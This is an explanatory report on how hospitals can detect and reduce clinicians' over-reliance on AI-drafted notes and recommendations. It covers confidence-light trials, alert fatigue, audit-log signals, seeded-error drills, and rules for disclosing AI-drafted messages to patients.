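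The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva republishes, explains how the light works. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average sets the colour. Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the test sets. Orange means that it is above that figure but below 100%. Green requires an average of 100%, so all three models must be completely confident. If the usual accuracy were 80%, the light would behave like this:

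| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 85%, 55% | 70% | Red |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result so far for any on-screen notice about AI, though the true benefit could be quite small. The 2025 trial, which found a 14-point drop, compared flawed advice with error-free advice, whereas both groups in the newer trial had the same flawed advice. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the notice reverses half the drop.

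The result also can't show which part of the notice worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the light. The figure is the same on all six cases, while the light is specific to each case. The light may have directed physicians to the bad recommendations, the figure may have made them more careful throughout, or the two may have worked only in combination. To find out, the researchers would need four groups: one shown neither part, one shown only the figure, one shown only the light, and one shown both.

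The answer affects a hospital's budget because an accuracy figure costs almost nothing to display, while a light like this one requires three extra model calls for every output. If the figure produced most of the benefit, a hospital could display its own numbers instead. Stanford found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary when it checked ChatEHR, so a notice there could at least give physicians something to look for: "Summaries from this tool contain about two unsupported statements on average."

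The control group saw no warning at all, so the trial doesn't show that the traffic light is better than an ordinary banner. The session lasted about 75 minutes, which is too short to show much about the light's effect after six months of daily use. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, an error rate that no hospital should accept from a working tool. When errors are rare, most red lights may be false alarms, and physicians could learn to ignore them.

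### When the light is green and the answer is wrong

The strict rule for green should make a false green light uncommon, and the standard AI safety warnings stay on the screen when the light is green. But physicians will probably pay less attention to a small warning that is always there than to a green light and "100%". A physician who would have checked the recommendation may now see no need to.

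The light probably performs better in a trial with planted errors than it would on a ward. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors that ChatGPT had not made itself, and a capable model, including ChatGPT, has a fair chance of detecting them. A model is less likely to detect its own errors, because it generated them as plausible text. Other models may well miss them too, especially if they were trained on similar text. Using models from three companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

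Three models can also all give high confidence ratings because they lack the same fact. If the hospital had given them the drafting tool's 11 notes and used them to rate the pneumonia summary, the light might have been green, and Dr. Varga would have had less reason to wonder about the change of antibiotics.

A count such as "Based on 11 of 12 notes" avoids this trap, but it could still become a generic notice. If the tool never receives certain types of note, the count will be incomplete for nearly every patient who stays more than a night or two, and physicians will stop reading it. The hospital could limit the notice to cases where an excluded note was written within a few hours of a drug being stopped. Dr. Varga would then rarely see it, and it would point to the right page.

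Later evidence doesn't always correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though the feedback they received made it possible. A physician who has accepted a false green light may likewise fail to notice when the patient's progress contradicts it.

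As a precaution, the hospital could ask physicians to check a small random sample of the outputs with green lights. This would keep them in the habit of checking and let the hospital estimate how often a green light is wrong.

### Pop-ups and passive markers in real clinics

A banner or coloured light does nothing if the clinician doesn't look at it. Research on older kinds of decision support shows how often clinicians overlook such warnings.

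Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran a randomised trial in the live Epic system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A statistical model calculated each neurology patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. The first was an interruptive alert that suggested assessing the patient's suicide risk. The second was a passive marker in the patient's summary panel, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", that showed the alert's message when the clinician hovered over it.

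Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the interruptive alert (42%) but only 12 of 307 with the marker (4%). A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither display, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so there was no sign that the marker was better than no display. The alert and the marker showed the same message and offered the same actions, so the difference between them came from whether the message interrupted the clinician.

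Many hospitals nevertheless prefer the passive form. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020), a review of 44 studies, found passive displays in 22 and interruptive alerts in 18. Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians tend to prefer passive displays, even though they know they may overlook them. The evidence that passive displays work is limited. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of research on prescribing alerts, all the studies of passive alerts had positive results, but none was randomised.

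The Vanderbilt alert's results don't show that hospitals should turn their AI banners into pop-ups. The alert encouraged clinicians to act on a model's prediction, while a warning about AI should make them doubt the output when it's wrong. Interruptions may be good at prompting action but poor at prompting doubt. If the prediction is wrong, an alert that is better at prompting action could even increase over-reliance.

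The Vanderbilt alert also had two advantages over a typical AI banner, such as "Review for accuracy" on every draft. It appeared in fewer than 4% of visits, and it proposed a specific action. Stronger interruptions can also cause harm. One alert in the review of prescribing alerts was close to a "hard stop", meaning that clinicians could hardly proceed past it, and it caused clinically important delays in treatment.

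### What override rates reveal about alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most interruptive alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts about drug orders. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large academic health system where, each month, such alerts appeared 53,106 times in inpatient care and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is too short to compare a discharge summary with a chart.

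Override rates can be high even when clinicians are paying attention to alerts. In the studies of drug-order alerts, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they selected a reason saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some probably did, but others may have selected a reason just to close the alert quickly.

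Ray and Wilson (2026) examined existing systematic reviews and found that researchers often cite alert fatigue as a problem but define it poorly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible explanations that call for different remedies. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too many messages to sort the useful ones from the rest. The second is desensitization, in which they get used to a particular alert and respond to it less over time.

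They tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians around New York, covering more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Those who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, and those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

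The evidence on desensitization was mixed. Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders and found no steady decline. But they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts for recruiting patients into a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both studies were observational, and clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways from those who received few.

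If overload and repetition are the main causes, an AI banner on every draft is a poor design. It repeats the same words each time someone drafts a note for the same patient, and it adds to the other messages on the screen. Changing its colour every few months would counter desensitization but wouldn't reduce the number of messages. Hospitals would do better to show notices only on drafts with a specific problem. It is uncertain how much this research applies to banners, though, because it counts responses to alerts and a banner requires no response.

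False alarms can also get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes. This could affect the man with pneumonia even after someone adds penicillin to his allergy list. The next physician to prescribe it will see an alert, but clinicians override 46% to 95% of allergy alerts.

Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart. "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal," one explained. A notice about a missing night note would be most useful while Dr. Varga is reading the paragraph about the antibiotics, rather than when she clicks "Sign" and is trying to finish.

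### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have counted the errors that clinicians let through in AI drafts with and without a banner in a live EHR. The vignette experiments measured responses to AI advice, but not in real care. The trials in real care tested prompts to do something for the patient.

The software for such a trial already exists. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the EHR itself randomized patients with acute kidney injury. For those in the control group, it generated a silent alert, which the log recorded but no clinician saw. A hospital could randomize its banner the same way and use the AI event log to record who saw it. It should randomize physicians rather than individual drafts, because a physician who sees the banner on only some drafts may assume that the others are safe.

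Finding the errors would be much harder. Researchers can't plant errors in the records of real patients, so they would have to wait for them to occur naturally. Suppose physicians catch 30% of serious errors without a banner and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 40%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, it would need about 360 flawed drafts in each group. If one draft in ten is seriously flawed, that means 3,600 drafts per group, and reviewers would have to check all 7,200 to find the flawed ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,200 hours. The trial would have to be even larger because drafts signed by the same physician aren't independent.

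A hospital could start more cheaply by testing the banner in a training copy of the EHR. Physicians could work through invented patients, some with planted errors, with only half of the physicians seeing the banner. All of them would know it was an exercise and would probably be more careful than usual. Even so, if the banner made no difference there, the hospital would have little reason to expect more from it on a busy ward.

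### Labels that suggest somebody checked

A notice can also make readers less careful if they take it to mean that someone else has already checked the text. Once Dr. Varga's banner is gone, a colleague might assume that somebody has reviewed the text. Readers may take "AI assisted" to mean that a person did most of the writing. "AI draft, signed by Dr. Varga" is accurate, but the family doctor may assume that Dr. Varga checked every sentence before signing.

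The Vanderbilt trial shows that a click can be poor evidence that the work was done. Clinicians responded to the interruptive alert by choosing to assess the patient in 121 visits, but only 63 of those visits had a documented assessment. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down. Still, if the software had labeled each of these visits "Suicide risk assessed" because of the click, nearly half of the labels would have had no documentation to support them.

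A confirmation at signing has the same weakness. Dr. Varga could sincerely confirm that she had reviewed the text without having compared it with the notes in the chart. If the EHR then displays "AI draft, reviewed by physician", the label wrongly implies to the next reader that she made that comparison.

Hospitals can avoid the worst of this by limiting the label to what the software can verify. The EHR can verify that Dr. Varga signed the summary, so "signed" is safer than "reviewed". A narrower confirmation, such as "I compared the allergies with the chart", would give the next reader more information. But it would take extra time on every summary, and physicians could come to tick it as automatically as they dismiss drug alerts.

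It is unclear how much a "reviewed" label changes the next reader's behaviour, but this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could send the pneumonia summary to three groups of family doctors, with no label, with "AI draft", or with "AI draft, reviewed by physician", and count how many in each group ask why the antibiotics changed. If doctors who see the "reviewed" label ask least often, hospitals should leave that word off unless they know what the reviewer compared.

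## Can logs show whether clinicians rely on AI too much?

A log can show what a clinician did with AI output, but rarely whether the output was wrong. If the night physician had stopped ampicillin for a trivial reason, it would have been fine for Dr. Varga to sign, and the log would have looked the same.

Still, a hospital can get several signals from its AI event log and access log:

| Signal | What the hospital measures | Dr. Varga's draft | Why it can mislead |
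|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of outputs the clinician uses | Accepted | Correct output deserves acceptance |
| Override rate and reasons | Share the clinician rejects, with any reason given | No override | Some overrides reject correct advice, and clinicians may pick any reason that closes the box |
| Amount of editing | Difference between the draft and the signed text | One date changed | A tiny edit can fix a serious error, and a long one may only change the style |
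| Time before signing | Time from the draft's appearance to the signature | 3 min 34 s | The clinician may know the patient well, or may have answered the phone |
| Source opened | Chart pages viewed before signing | Laboratory results, but not the night note | The clinician may have read a page earlier, or opened it without reading it |

Even the acceptance rate depends on whether the hospital counts all the drafts a clinician receives or only those she opens. If a physician receives 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, opens 20 and sends 18, she has accepted 90% of the drafts she opened but only 18% of those she received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians made little use of such drafts in live pilots.

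Time and source views are better at showing that a check didn't happen than that it did. At 240 words a minute, Dr. Varga would need 78 seconds to read her 312-word draft. If she had signed it after ten seconds, the hospital could be fairly sure she hadn't read it all. She took over three minutes, which was enough time to read the draft but doesn't prove that she did.

Averages are no easier to interpret. At one academic health system, clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the chart before they had AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterward, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. The difference may be due to chance. If it's real, the summaries may have reduced the time clinicians spent searching, or clinicians may have stopped checking things they used to check.

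Quick acceptance of AI advice can also be sensible. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including one that put clinicians under time pressure. Under that pressure, clinicians without AI made worse diagnoses, but those with AI advice relied on it and did as well as clinicians with no time limit.

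Source views could be the most useful signal for drafts with citations, because a click on a citation shows which statement the clinician wanted to verify. However, no published study seems to report how often clinicians click these citations.

### Two clinicians with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two clinicians each see 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Each accepts 90. To compare them, the hospital needs two rates:

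Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
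| Under-reliance rate | 0 ÷ 90 = 0% | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% |

Clinician A makes no mistakes, while B makes 18. B accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, so B's judgement adds nothing. B would get about the same result by rejecting every tenth recommendation without reading it.

A third clinician could also accept 90 recommendations, made up of 80 right ones and all ten wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any over-reliance rate from 0% to 100%. A higher acceptance rate narrows this range. A clinician who accepts 97 recommendations must have accepted at least seven wrong ones, because only 90 were right. But the hospital can work this out only if it knows how often the tool is wrong.

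Acceptance also doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone. In an experiment on matching photographs of faces, participants' own first decisions agreed with the AI in 89% of the cases where its advice was correct, according to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. A log of final decisions would count all of these agreements as acceptances.

Researchers can tell whether AI advice influenced a clinician or only matched what the clinician already thought if they record the clinician's answer before the advice appears. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this with dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched after correct AI advice in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). Those whose first answer was right kept it after wrong AI advice in 86% (487 of 569).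 This group's main problem was under-reliance, so making them more sceptical of AI would probably have hurt their patients.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to define over-reliance, which occurs only when people follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. By this definition, a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis that she would have made anyway isn't over-reliant. The simpler rate in the table counts her because the error still reached the patient. A hospital that wants to prevent harm can use the simpler rate, but it needs the stricter definition to find out whether the AI made its clinicians' decisions worse.

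### Fewer edits, more errors

AI-drafted text has no accept button, so hospitals often measure how much clinicians edit it. Small and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York showed why this is risky. For 100 general medicine admissions, they compared the hospital course that Epic's tool drafted with the one that the patient's clinicians wrote. Ten resident physicians spent ten minutes with each patient's chart, then had three minutes to improve each version without being told which came from AI.

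The residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI versions as more complete but slightly worse at avoiding false or invented statements. Of 200 accuracy ratings, 52 favoured the physicians' version (43 of them only slightly), 19 favoured the AI version, and 129 showed no difference.

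A hospital can't conclude from the editing figures alone that the AI drafts were more accurate. The measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It doesn't reflect how much each change matters. Small and colleagues divided the distance by the length of the longer text, which lowers the percentage for the AI drafts because they were longer. The difference in the raw number of changed characters wasn't statistically significant.

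The study doesn't prove that the residents over-relied on AI. The senior physicians rated only the edited texts, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors and the residents may have removed the same share from both kinds of draft. The conditions were also artificial. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), an invited commentary, points out that the residents didn't know the patients and may have had too little time to find subtle errors. Dr. Varga, who met her patient on the morning of his discharge, was in a similar position.

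In live use at the University of California, Davis, the amount of editing varied widely between physicians. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of these notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of those unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%.

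The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, and 5.3% had at least one error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If drafts with serious errors were as likely as any others to go unedited, the pilot would have produced about 60 unedited notes with a serious error (7,545 × 0.149 × 0.053). If physicians noticed and corrected every serious error, it would have produced none. The editing data don't show the actual number.

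The ear, nose and throat specialists found no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, but they edited more than the family doctors and internists. They changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. They were most likely changing style or adding detail, although only 21 of their notes had editing data, and these weren't necessarily the notes they rated. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the related criticism that scores comparing whole notes don't show which content changed.

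Hospitals can't easily compare their editing figures. NYU Langone counted characters, while the vendor at Davis counted words, so the median of 9% at Davis doesn't show that physicians there checked less carefully than those at NYU Langone. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* reports that there is no established standard for audit trails of note generation.

### Editing a message without fixing it

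In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other described a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

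Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts.

These figures also show that an edit is weak evidence that a physician caught the error. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited it and left the error in. A log would record those four as having reviewed the draft.

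The physicians' opinions would not have been a better warning, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a similar gap in a pilot experiment with mostly nurses. Participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

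The study by Biro and colleagues was a small simulation with no group that wrote its own replies, so it can't show how many of these errors the physicians would have made without AI drafts. Physicians may also be more careful with real patients. In the live pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it, but the simulation shows that an edited draft can still contain its original error.

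### An independent check of a sample

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of AI-drafted notes that physicians leave unedited and the share they edit heavily. If the unedited share rises from 15% to 40% in a year, either the drafts have improved or physicians are checking less. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of the drafts with the charts.

The hospital should sample both accepted and rejected output. Suppose clinicians accept 900 of 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers check all 100 rejected recommendations and find that 40 were wrong. They also check 100 of the accepted ones and find that five were wrong, which suggests about 45 errors among all 900.

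| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Rejected | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Clinicians accepted 45 of the 85 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 53%, and rejected 60 of the 915 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of about 7%. If the hospital had checked only the accepted recommendations, it would have found that 95% were right but could not have calculated either rate.

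The 53% is a rough estimate because it depends on only five errors. Because of chance in which accepted recommendations were sampled, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 72%. That estimate might be good enough to decide that a tool needs attention, but the sample is too small to judge individual clinicians.

The reviewers shouldn't be the clinicians who made the original decisions. At Davis, physicians rated their own drafts. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but a physician who misses an omission when signing a note may well miss it again when rating the draft.

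A recent pilot at Stanford Health Care has the same limitation. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, an AI agent emailed draft hospital courses overnight for ten weeks to the 11 senior physicians on a general medicine unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University (2026) says the findings showed the summaries were safe, but the published paper's title describes its safety outcomes as "physician-reported".

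Ideally, reviewers would count errors in both the draft and the signed text. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital with such figures would know how many errors its clinicians remove and how many they leave in.

### Planting errors on purpose

In a seeded-error test, the hospital knows where the errors are, so it doesn't have to search thousands of drafts for them. Hunter and colleagues propose running such tests at work, which they call "reliance drills", and compare them to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees. In their medical example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the software inserts a small but important medical mistake in about one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that email, the system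 blocks it, alerts the doctor to the mistake, and flags possible over-reliance.

At that frequency, a doctor who handles 20 drafts a day for 250 days a year would get about five tests. A doctor who catches only half of all errors would have a 19% chance of catching at least four of the five, so the result is weak evidence about any one person. With 200 doctors, the hospital would have about 1,000 results a year and could see which kinds of error doctors miss.

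Planting errors in live care is hard to justify for many tasks. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where work is rushed, decisions are irreversible or few other safeguards exist, and they would let doctors suspend the drills when the risk is too high. Blocking the "send" button doesn't remove every danger. A physician might read a false potassium result planted in a draft and order treatment before returning to the draft, exposing the patient to a risk they hadn't agreed to.

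Non-urgent emails may be safe enough for live drills if the block works reliably. A training copy of the EHR is a better place for drills on discharge summaries and treatment advice. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes simulated visits in which medical trainees correct AI notes with planted errors that become harder to find. The trainees would also estimate how well they did and compare that with the number of errors they caught. Raka and colleagues write that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the AI notes they sign.

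Hospitals could also use training exercises to learn which behaviors to track in the live logs. Suppose a hospital records editing, time and source views during a simulation, and finds that physicians who open the cited notes catch 70% of the planted errors, while the others catch 20%. It would then have some reason to track source views on the wards. If the amount of editing didn't predict who caught the errors, the hospital could stop reporting it. The link between opening notes and catching errors might be weaker in real care, so the hospital should compare it with the results of its sample checks.

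Hunter and colleagues haven't tested whether drills reduce over-reliance. They suggest a trial with about 150 medical students in three groups: one without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would also show whether the drills lead students to reject good advice.

### Clinician alone, AI alone, and both together

Even an accurate over-reliance rate doesn't show whether clinicians do better with the tool than without it. Suppose clinicians using a diagnostic tool are right 88% of the time. The tool helps if they would have been right 80% of the time alone and makes them worse if they would have been right 92% of the time, but the log of AI use would be the same in both cases.

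The AI's own accuracy matters too. If it is right 95% of the time and clinicians using it are right only 88% of the time, they are probably rejecting a lot of good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot outperformed physicians on a diagnostic task, yet giving physicians access to it didn't improve their results. They therefore recommend measuring the performance of the clinician alone, the AI alone and both together, along with clinicians' trust in the tool and how often they accept its advice. Their goal is "appropriate trust," which means accepting AI advice only when the advice merits it.

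Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and five measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice and called it over-reliance or automation bias. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so the study by Biro and colleagues would have been too small to include.

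An AI event log can record the AI's answer and the final decision, but not what the clinician would have decided without the AI. Health systems can find this out by asking clinicians for an answer before showing them the AI's, but this adds work and may change the result. In one study in the review, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

Another way is to turn the tool off for some clinicians, as in Bern's trial of intensive care alarms. NYU Langone plans a similar randomised trial of its drafting tool, measuring note quality and time spent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The trial would be more informative if reviewers also counted errors in both groups' signed summaries.

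Comparing clinicians who chose to use AI with those who didn't is less reliable because the two groups may differ in other ways. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments spent 22 fewer seconds actively editing a note when AI had helped write it. But among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, editing time did not differ significantly between the two.

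### When clinicians know the log counts their overrides

No study seems to have measured how clinicians behave once they know that their hospital counts overrides or review times. Hunter and colleagues expect drills to cause some problems that this counting could also cause. Staff may become anxious, reject too much AI advice, or switch to AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Switching to unmonitored tools would be particularly bad for a log, because the log would no longer record the riskiest use of AI.

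A target for overrides could easily do harm. Suppose the hospital decides that a 90% acceptance rate is too high and tells clinicians A and B to reject 20 of every 100 recommendations. B, who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, rejects ten more at random, probably nine correct and one wrong. B's over-reliance rate falls from 90% to 80%, but the under-reliance rate rises from 10% to 20%, and B's mistakes rise from 18 to 26. A, who had made no mistakes, must now reject ten correct recommendations to meet the target.

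Other measures are even easier to satisfy without checking the draft. A physician can leave it open while she does something else, or open a citation and close it without reading it. Source views might predict careful checking in a simulation but stop predicting it once physicians know that managers are monitoring those views. The hospital would then need to repeat the simulation or rely more on sample checks.

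Reporting these signals by ward or task, without ranking individuals, would help and would also make clinicians feel less watched. If most physicians on a ward miss the same kind of omission, the drafting tool or the screen probably needs to change. Hunter and colleagues suggest private warnings, then training, for individuals who repeatedly miss errors, and workplace changes when the problem is widespread.

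Feedback on specific cases may be more useful to clinicians than their override rates. None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and they want researchers to test it. Dr. Varga, for example, could see the signed summary next to the night physician's note, with the missing reaction highlighted. She would learn what kind of fact the drafting tool leaves out and that drug changes on day two are worth looking up.

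## How are patients told that AI was used?

The man with pneumonia never saw the banner on Dr. Varga's screen, and his signed discharge summary doesn't mention that a model drafted it. Whether patients find out that AI was used in their care depends mostly on their hospital's policy and the state they live in.

Much of the debate has been about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Patients can write to their clinicians through MyChart, Epic's patient portal, and Epic sells an AI tool that drafts the replies. In September 2024, ClearHealthCosts (2024) quoted a New York Times report that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the tool. Many of the patients who received these replies did not know that AI had drafted them.

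### UC San Diego's automatic disclosure

UC San Diego Health began testing AI-drafted replies to patient messages in April 2023. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, a draft usually appeared within a minute. The physician could then click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". By default, a reply that started with the draft included the statement "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

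The health system's AI governance committee had debated whether to tell patients at all. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, the arguments against disclosure were that clinicians already use other shortcuts when they write and that mentioning generative AI could worry patients.

The comparison with other shortcuts is weak because a language model can add new medical advice, whereas a person has written and approved the text of a saved template. In one exchange that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce, the AI draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy, although clinical advice was outside the tool's scope. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and wrote that an X-ray probably wouldn't show much unless there had been an injury.

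The committee chose to disclose AI use because its members thought AI-assisted replies might differ from a clinician's usual style, and patients who noticed could doubt that the replies were authentic. This argument will weaken if the tools learn to imitate individual physicians, as one pilot participant hoped. A more lasting reason for disclosure is that patients may want to question a message more closely if they know software wrote part of it.

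In *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025) write that hundreds of other institutions have adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on what to tell patients. They want professional organisations, such as the American Medical Association and the National Academy of Medicine, to develop national guidelines.

Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, by contrast, has "really no disclosure per se" because doctors still write and send their own messages, its chief information officer, Tom Gillette, says in TechTarget's *Health IT pros talk AI transparency in the patient experience*. Clinicians there must review every AI-drafted reply, and many delete the draft. His reasoning is sound for doctors who delete the draft, but much less convincing for those who send it unchanged.

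### How patients react to AI drafts and AI labels

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested whether disclosing AI use makes patients less satisfied. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke's health system, and 1,455 responded.

Each participant read up to three invented exchanges, one a week. The patient's message was about a medication refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Either a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, which was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. This made 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3). The researchers made some labels false so they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

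On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher with AI replies than with human ones (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), and rated how cared for they felt 0.43 points higher. But their satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when a reply was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as human (0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than when it had no label (0.01 to 0.17).

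The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether a human or AI had written the text. If the effects of authorship and labelling add together, an AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled human one (0.30 − 0.09). With the AI label, 78% of responses expressed satisfaction, compared with 81% with no label. The committee's fear of worrying patients therefore seems exaggerated, at least for patients like these.

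The preference for AI text could be smaller in practice. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and physicians often shorten drafts. The draft about the elbow went from 103 words to 59. The respondents were also older and better educated than the members who didn't respond, and they were reading about someone else's problem. The survey also didn't measure how patients feel if they receive unlabelled AI messages for a year and then find out. UC San Diego was trying to prevent the loss of trust that could follow.

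In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues write that Duke is adopting this approach. But patients may like the wording partly because it plays down the AI's role. "Automated tools" could mean a spell-checker, and "written by Dr. T." overstates the doctor's role if Dr. T. changed only two words of the AI's draft. UC San Diego's statement doesn't mention AI either.

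### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030, took effect in January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message to a patient about the patient's health. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters don't count. The message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, and clear instructions for reaching a human. The placement of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

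| Medium | Where the disclaimer goes |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and similar messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

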